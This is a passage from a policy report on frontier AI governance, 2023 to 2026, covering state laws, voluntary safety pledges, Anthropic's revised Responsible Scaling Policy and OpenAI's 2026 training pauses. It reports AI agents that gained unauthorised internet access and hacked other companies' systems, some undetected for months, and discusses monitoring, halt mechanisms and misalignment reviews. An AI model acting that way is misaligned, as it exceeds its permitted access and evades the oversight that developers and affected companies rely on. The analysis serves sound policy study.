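OpenAI's response shows how a company can separate what the law requires from what it has promised voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators that it names as its framework under SB 53. It also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. In the new document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable, partly by what it calls "holistic judgment". California could probably fine OpenAI for breaking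 a promise in the new document, but a promise that appears only in the older one is harder to enforce unless OpenAI misleads the public about it.

Anthropic supported SB 53 on the grounds that it would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did, which suggests the law would require little change from them. Its better argument was that without the law, competition might tempt developers to disclose less. Business groups objected that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and that the law would miss small developers whose models were just as dangerous.

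### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. Illinois followed in 2026. All three states now rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules.

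The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Much of what the code requires goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. OpenAI's new framework, for example, is the public summary of a fuller document.

| | What developers publish | What it forbids | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Attorney General, through the courts |
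| SB 53 | Safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Misleading statements, retaliation, breaking one's own framework | Attorney General, with fines of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act (as amended) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Attorney General, with a new state office to oversee developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | Going ahead with a model whose risks the developer itself finds unacceptable | European Commission, which can fine a developer or restrict its model under the AI Act |

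### What 2026 added

In 2026 Newsom revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years before, as Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, he cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He asked officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, auditors stationed inside developers' laboratories, and a wider definition of the incidents developers must report.

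Newsom had also just signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor, as Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A developer that volunteers for an assessment under SB 813 can cite it in court if it is later sued over harm from its AI, but the assessment does not settle the case.

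The officials' recommendations came out in November, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They want the state to set minimum safety standards and to require outside testing during training, development and deployment. Under their proposals, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human help. None of this is law yet, but Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

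SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the governor wanted stronger rules by September, which looks like momentum towards stronger rules. Supporters of disclosure had predicted something similar. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi and twelve others, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules and a "critical first step" towards them.

But the incidents alone may have been enough. California is not due to publish its first summary of reported incidents until 2027, so that summary can't have persuaded anyone in 2026, though officials may have seen confidential reports. Newsom also asked for a wider definition specifically to cover the recent incidents, which suggests that SB 53 had missed at least some of them. Under the current law, a developer losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if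 the incident fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. SB 53 did not prevent the harder demand, but its disclosures probably did less to bring that demand about than the hacking did.

Congress could still lock in the disclosure rules. If it copied the three state laws and barred states from going further, those rules would become the most that any state could demand. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs welcomed the laws as progress towards a common national baseline (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's recommendations as a floor rather than a ceiling. For now the White House prefers to let the industry police itself, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

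### When nobody has to publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows what developers disclosed when they had little legal duty to. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 questions, including what data they trained a model on and what they pay the people who label that data.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
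| December 2025 | 40 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that ten companies scored between 12 and 54 in the index's first edition. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored companies again six months later and found that the average had risen by 21 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that most of this gain, which had looked like a response to embarrassment, was gone, and that companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing power.

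Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised their questions for 2025, so the scores are not strictly comparable, and they added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding these companies doesn't explain the whole fall. The 2025 index covered 13 companies, and the weakest group averaged about 15 (Stanford, 2025). Even if those three newcomers had each scored 15, the other ten would have averaged between 47 and 48. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

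A low score had few consequences for a company, because nobody could fine it and few customers choose a chatbot by its score. The decline supports Anthropic's argument that competition can erode voluntary disclosure. It can't show whether SB 53 helps, because all three editions came out before the law took effect.

### Who used the information, and who could act on it

Food manufacturers had the most immediate use for the trans fat label, because each could see its competitors' figures. New York City's board of health and the FDA already had the power to ban the ingredient, so they could follow the label with a ban. Journalists, investors and neighbours used the toxic release figures. The EPA collected those figures but had to rely on other laws to limit releases.

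The FDA had the power to act, but it took eleven years to grant what CSPI had asked for in 2004. Still, campaigners who wanted a ban knew which agency to petition and what they had to show. In California, someone who reads a developer's framework and thinks a model is too dangerous to release can complain to the Attorney General, who can sue only if the developer has broken the disclosure law or its own rules. The European Commission's position is closer to the FDA's, because the Commission can restrict a model.

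The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, also has to make its annual summary anonymous and combine incidents from different companies. This removes much of what made the toxic release figures embarrassing. Legislators could learn from the first summary, due in 2027, that developers had reported five serious incidents, but not which developers.

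## Frontier AI developers' safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

The safety frameworks that three American states now require began as voluntary promises. Between 2023 and 2026, AI developers signed three joint pledges, and the largest developers also wrote their own policies. Anthropic's policy came closest to an escalation ladder, because the company set out more demanding safeguards for more capable models before it had built those models.

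### Three joint pledges

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to report publicly what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Other commitments were too vague to break, such as using AI to help with society's greatest challenges. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until laws covered much the same issues. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024.

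The second pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more demanding. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating how much risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below that threshold. China's government did not join, but two Chinese companies signed, according to *The Paris Summit*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank EPC.

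The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, where governments and companies were supposed to agree on risk thresholds, according to TVC News. By then governments were more interested in attracting AI companies. In the summit's statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, participants merely "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. The United States and Britain declined to sign it.

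France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the third pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

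| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Outside experts do some of the testing before release | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | Companies support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Limits on risk | None | Each company sets its own | None, but signers will work on a common framework |
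| Stopping | None | No development or release if risks stay above the company's limit | Companies build ways to shut a model down, including during training |
| Publication | Abilities, limits and suitable uses | A safety framework, and how the company applies it | Abilities, limits and known risks, with test results in a standard format |
| Warnings to others | Companies share information about risks | Companies work towards sharing information | Signers "recognize the value" of common categories and timely reports for serious incidents |
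| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None |

The promises about publication grew more specific. Signers of the Paris Call agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare developers much more easily than they can under SB 53, California's disclosure law.

The promise of outside testing became weaker. In 2023 the companies said that independent experts would do part of the testing. The Paris Call says only that developers will support such testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that changes nothing can probably claim to comply.

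The promise to stop also changed between Seoul and Paris. In Seoul, each company said it would hold back a model that was too dangerous by its own definition. In Paris, companies promised to have the means to shut a model down but did not say when they would use them, so a developer could keep the promise without ever shutting a model down.

The signers of the Paris Call promised "strict compliance" with the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This clause could come to constrain a developer, but how much depends on whether its government sets any such standards. The American state laws so far mostly leave developers to write their own.

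CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call was weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that it contains no shared risk limits. The year before, CeSIA had helped to organise an appeal for governments to agree on clear, verifiable limits for AI by the end of 2026. The Paris Call came seven weeks before that deadline and set no such limits. CeSIA's criticism fairly describes the text, which makes a weaker commitment to stopping than the one many of the same companies had signed in Seoul.

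### How well companies kept the first two

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

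A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about their security, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. The low scores still matter, even if some of the companies had good security, because campaigners can make little use of a promise in their next demand if nobody outside the company can check it.

The easiest check on the Seoul pledge is whether a company published a safety framework at all. METR counted twelve frameworks, but sixteen companies signed in Seoul and several others joined later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

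These are harsh standards for documents that were mostly less than two years old. The more useful finding is that companies generally failed to quantify how much risk they would accept or specify which capabilities would make them pause. This is consistent with METR finding halting conditions in eight of the frameworks, because a company can promise to halt if a risk becomes unacceptable without defining what counts as unacceptable.

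### Anthropic's ladder

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The policy consisted largely of if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to know more by the time it needed them.

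Anthropic (2026) later explained how it had hoped its policy would work. Its staff would build safeguards faster because they would treat them as a condition of launching a model. Competitors would write similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It already expected that some of the highest safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to put in place alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time those safeguards were needed.

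Anthropic also included an exception in its policy, which it later widened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would then also have to press the US government for regulation. The second version was far more likely to apply, because it required only one careless competitor with a strong model.

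The first year went fairly well. In its review of that year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. This may well have improved the tests, but it also meant that Anthropic relaxed a deadline after missing it.

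In May 2025 Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect as a precaution, without being certain that its model had crossed the threshold requiring them. It used classifiers, separate programs that read what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also tightened security around the model weights. Eight days earlier, it had changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before the safeguards took effect.

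The best evidence for momentum in the history of these pledges is that Anthropic set a requirement for models that did not yet exist, then met most of it when they did. The company says that the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that some competitors have since added similar ones. The main weakness of this evidence is that Anthropic is describing its own success. It also had strong legal and commercial reasons to keep a public chatbot from helping someone make a weapon, so it might have built the classifiers anyway.

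Anthropic also said it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Higher levels would have been a much harder test of the policy.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had previously called "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that language and separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

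| If a model could | Before February 2026 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams can't use the model to cause catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Stronger safeguards, never clearly defined | ASL-3 safeguards for more kinds of use, and policy advice to governments | A similar argument covering well-funded teams, probably with security against state hackers |
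| Speed up AI research dramatically | Stronger safeguards, including security against state hackers | Security research, full records of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and an outside review | A strong argument covering states, the company's own staff and the model itself |
| Cause catastrophic harm that safeguards can't keep acceptably unlikely | An implied promise to pause | No promise to pause | Governance by third parties who judge each developer's argument |

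Anthropic kept the step it had already taken and turned most of the higher steps into recommendations. The eight British restaurant companies that left the Better Chicken Commitment similarly kept the cheaper changes and dropped the switch to a new breed, though Anthropic was much more open about its reasons.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because better models were available by the time such a trial ended. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade others to act, but persuading them would be hard if it wasn't sure that a model had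 crossed one.

The federal government had also become more interested in competing with other countries than in safety. Some of the highest safeguards were out of reach. The research organisation RAND had called its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

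Williams and Freund add a reason that is relevant to if-then commitments in general. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have brought Anthropic very expensive duties or even a pause. The people who judged whether a model was dangerous therefore worked for a company that would lose a great deal if they said yes. Ambiguous test results give a developer plenty of room to persuade itself that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, whereas an egg buyer can't easily persuade itself that caged hens are cage-free.

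The timing supports this worry. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to set out an "affirmative case" showing that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one year.

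Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same issues, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work. But Anthropic removed the requirement when the requirement was close to applying. Its promises had become harder to keep as they came closer to applying, whereas in the Dutch chicken barns and on Indonesian plantations the harder promise had become more practical by the time it fell due. Anthropic's safeguards had to stop stronger attackers, and it would have lost more ground to competitors by pausing.

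### Would a pause by one company help?

Competition was Anthropic's main reason for the change. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen".

The argument depends on how much a careful developer's pause would raise the risk from its competitors. To use made-up numbers, suppose the careful developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and those of its three competitors have a 2% chance each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 6%. But if the competitors also lose the benefit of its safety research and example, and their risk rises to 2.4% each, the total is about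 7.2%, slightly higher than without the pause.

The safer a company is than its competitors, the less its pause achieves and the more easily a side effect can cancel the benefit. On these numbers, Anthropic would be right if pausing made its competitors a fifth more dangerous. Nobody has measured this effect, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that the world needs it at the frontier of AI development.

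The example also leaves out how a pause might affect everyone else. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, because Anthropic would have given up so much. They also think it might have led governments to act on the competition problem. If the pause had made even one competitor stop, the total would have fallen to about 4%. A published report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but continues anyway is much less likely to have that effect.

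### What Anthropic offered instead

Anthropic replaced its old commitments with new ones. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Each report covers how the models might cause harm, what protections are in place and why Anthropic thinks it right to continue. The company must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals such as recording and analysing all its critical AI development work. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

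Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if the cost is comparable. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors do better or if it has a clear lead. If two developers had this rule, each would wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first, but if one did, the other would have to follow.

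The company revised the policy four more times in under five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defined the AI research threshold more clearly, and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
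| 3.4 | 8 July | The latest version, with reworded thresholds |

A commitment that leaves a company free to pause adds little, because every company already has that freedom. The April change to the Trust's powers was a real improvement. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to get an outside review only when a model was extremely capable and the company had also removed a lot from the published report.

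The revised thresholds are clearer but perhaps harder to reach. In February, a model met the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" an expert team. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that halved the team's work but could not replace the specialist would probably have met only the first definition. Anthropic says the new wording better fits the danger it is worried about, which may also be true.

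A model now meets the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a likely cause. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally get nine times as much out of their computing power and methods in a year, they would instead get 81 times as much (9 × 9).

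METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, conducted the most demanding review of the Risk Reports so far. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of their training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

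A company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to let METR see those examples, so the review counts in favour of the new policy, although it also counts against Anthropic's safeguards. The review also shows the limits of disclosure. If the models were safe mainly because they were not yet capable enough, that protection will disappear as they improve, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop when that happens.

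### Reactions to the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to agree with most of it. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would do more harm than good. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that any extra risk was small. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else, which was the choice they preferred. They felt dropping the promise lost little because they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause.

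They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own progress. They said it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of the most capable models, and that neither would have been much of a burden. They also argued that if only governments can solve the competition problem, Anthropic should have been lobbying much harder for strong regulation.

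Other critics were angrier because they had believed the promise. Anthropic had given the impression that it was bound to pause, despite the escape clause, and Williams and Freund say it failed to correct people who thought so. Some of those people now trust its newer commitments less, with good reason. The company described the policy as a public commitment but put the escape clause in a footnote. A supporter who had defended Anthropic because of that commitment would reasonably feel misled.

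This also creates a practical problem for campaigners. Moral entrapment, which Haack and colleagues described in banks, depends on critics being able to quote a company's promises back to it. Anthropic's critics loudly quoted its old promise, but the company did not restore it. The closest it came to a concession was the sentence in April about remaining free to pause.

### Other developers' escape clauses

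OpenAI published its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor.

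Under those conditions, OpenAI can't quietly lower its standards without breaking its own rules. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and remaining more protective than the least careful developer may not require much.

Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that whether it adopted the measures in its framework might depend on whether the rest of the field did. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a danger that a competitor's model already posed might not count. Counting Anthropic, whose clause dates from October 2024, four leading developers had policies that allowed them to be less cautious if others were.

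Escape clauses thus spread through the industry much as the frameworks themselves did. Williams and Freund feared that competitors would treat Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Some of the weakening that the Future of Life Institute had found by July 2026 may have been imitation. But the companies also all faced the same competition, and three of the escape clauses predate version 3.0 by at least ten months.

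### Did the cheap steps lead to costly ones?

Some of the same companies signed later pledges too, but these were not consistently more demanding. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House, Seoul and Paris pledges, although Cohere joined the first one late. Google and Meta signed only the first two. The Seoul pledge committed companies to more than the White House pledge had, while the Paris pledge involved more disclosure and less restraint. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest case of a developer promising a moderately costly step and then taking it.

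The companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises. They kept about half of the White House commitments, as far as outsiders could tell, and many of the Seoul signers produced frameworks with large gaps. No developer publicly declared that a model had passed its limit and could not be made safe, so nobody can say whether they would have kept the promise to stop, which several weakened before it could be tested.

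The industry's standard for disclosure did rise. Before September 2023 no developer had a safety framework, and two years later most of the leading American developers had one. Williams and Freund describe these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the later laws, and Anthropic says informing such laws was part of its plan. The connection is convincing because legislators copied the form of a document that companies were already publishing.

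But the companies' promises may also have limited what those laws required. They probably made SB 53 easier to pass, since it mostly required what the leading developers were already doing, and perhaps made it easier for the governor to be satisfied with it. The hacking incidents of 2026, not another round of pledges, then led California's officials to ask for more.

The promise to stop has become law only in a weak form. The European Union's Code of Practice includes such a promise, but lets each developer judge which risks are unacceptable. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which might have made Anthropic's old promise enforceable from January 2026. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote a separate document to meet its legal duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic could drop the implied promise to pause without the state's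 approval.

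## OpenAI's training pauses and the proposals for shared limits

In August 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, OpenAI announced that it had held back part of its training. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Both decisions followed incidents in which its models got internet access they were not supposed to have and, in July, broke into another company's systems.

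A pause burdens a developer from the day it starts, unlike most of the earlier pledges. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

### What OpenAI stopped

Right after the July incident, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this later stage of training,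 a model learns from rewards.

In the broader September pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and also stopped using them internally with tools, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

| | August slowdown | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two weeks for the main training pause; OpenAI gave no start date | 20 September to 1 October |
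| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many uses of Astra | Training, evaluation and tool use for the newest models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, and Astra work that met the new security rules | ChatGPT and other public services |
| Condition for resuming | Stricter security for each piece of work, and more evidence of good behaviour before the largest run | Confidence that OpenAI had "additional safeguards" |

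OpenAI itself decided whether it had met these conditions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the September condition from a company statement. The condition contains nothing an outsider could measure. In the same statement, OpenAI said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

OpenAI said in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and later that the September pause had hurt it competitively. It also abandoned the training run involved in the September incident and planned to start a new one. It never gave a figure for the cost of either pause.

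The only figure OpenAI gave was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers. The September pause lasted eleven days, or 3% of a year. Even if all of OpenAI's computers had stood idle throughout, a year of monitoring would use more computing than the pause lost if it covered more than about 15% of the company's total computing. The lasting safeguards may therefore cost more than the pause that drew attention to them, although a delay can also hurt a company in ways that computing costs don't measure.

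### What lasted after training resumed

While its training was still on hold, OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI now thinks a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

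This would shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue, much as the FDA's decision on trans fat did for food companies, except that OpenAI would judge its own evidence rather than submit it to a regulator. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each more capable model may behave in unexpected ways.

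OpenAI has gone further with its stage-by-stage reviews. Under the practices it described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools.

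### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see when OpenAI releases a model and read what it publishes about it, but they can't easily tell whether a training run stopped for eleven days, since ChatGPT worked as usual throughout. They also can't easily tell whether the internal reviews and the 35-second halt took place.

The law helps only a little. The framework OpenAI wrote to meet California and European Union requirements mainly covers released models. OpenAI says in the framework that it also covers internal use in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

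Most of the evidence therefore comes from OpenAI's own reports, which have had gaps. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had failed to disclose another incident involving its AI agents. Condon describes a further incident that the evaluator Transluce reported and OpenAI had not confirmed. Outsiders sometimes discover an incident because it affects their systems, but they would not discover in this way that OpenAI had ended a pause early.

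### Did the old pledges make the pauses possible?

A written threshold strongly influenced how OpenAI handled Astra. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development for a model with Critical abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra for that reason. OpenAI could have used the uncertain test results to justify carrying on, but it restricted the model on suspicion. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

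The framework explains the other pauses less well. According to Fortune, OpenAI paused some training in response to the July incident, and the evidence about Astra then led to further security restrictions. In September OpenAI was reacting to what a model had done rather than to a new finding about its abilities. It had already said it needed an approach broader than the framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

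There is better evidence that the August slowdown helped make the September pause possible. After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring and expected its safety, security and research teams to halt any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, yet it seems to have stopped more work. This looks like momentum from the safeguards OpenAI had built a few weeks earlier, after an incident, rather than from the pledges of 2023.

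### The incidents, and the employees' letter

The incidents were the obvious trigger, but they did not make every developer stop. Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer, but said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. 北京商报 reports, however, that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. OpenAI's July incident may have been worse, in which case the difference between the two companies' responses is little evidence about their policies.

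Many people inside the companies already wanted a way to slow down. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later had 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that automates AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

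The letter did not ask any company to pause, but its signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, so the August slowdown had sympathisers among OpenAI's research leaders. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes a similar view from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in an interview the same week that developers might have to pace themselves so that society could adapt. The letter may have made it easier for executives to slow down, or they may have signed and encouraged it because they already meant to. It also came about a week after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, so it is hard to treat the letter as a separate cause of the slowdown.

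### Was OpenAI trying to head off a law?

Politicians were threatening to intervene. On 10 August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, reported that members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. TechSpot asked how much a threat Senator Bernie Sanders made that day had influenced the slowdown. OpenAI had announced the restrictions on Astra three days earlier, though lawmakers may well have been pressing the company before then. In September, two days before OpenAI's second pause began, California's governor asked officials to study a kill switch.

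That month, however, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four California bills, including the two on outside assessors and auditors that Newsom signed. OpenAI resembled the chocolate makers who want Europe's deforestation rules to bind their competitors too, more than it resembled the firms that Maxwell and colleagues modelled. It would also gain from helping to write the rules.

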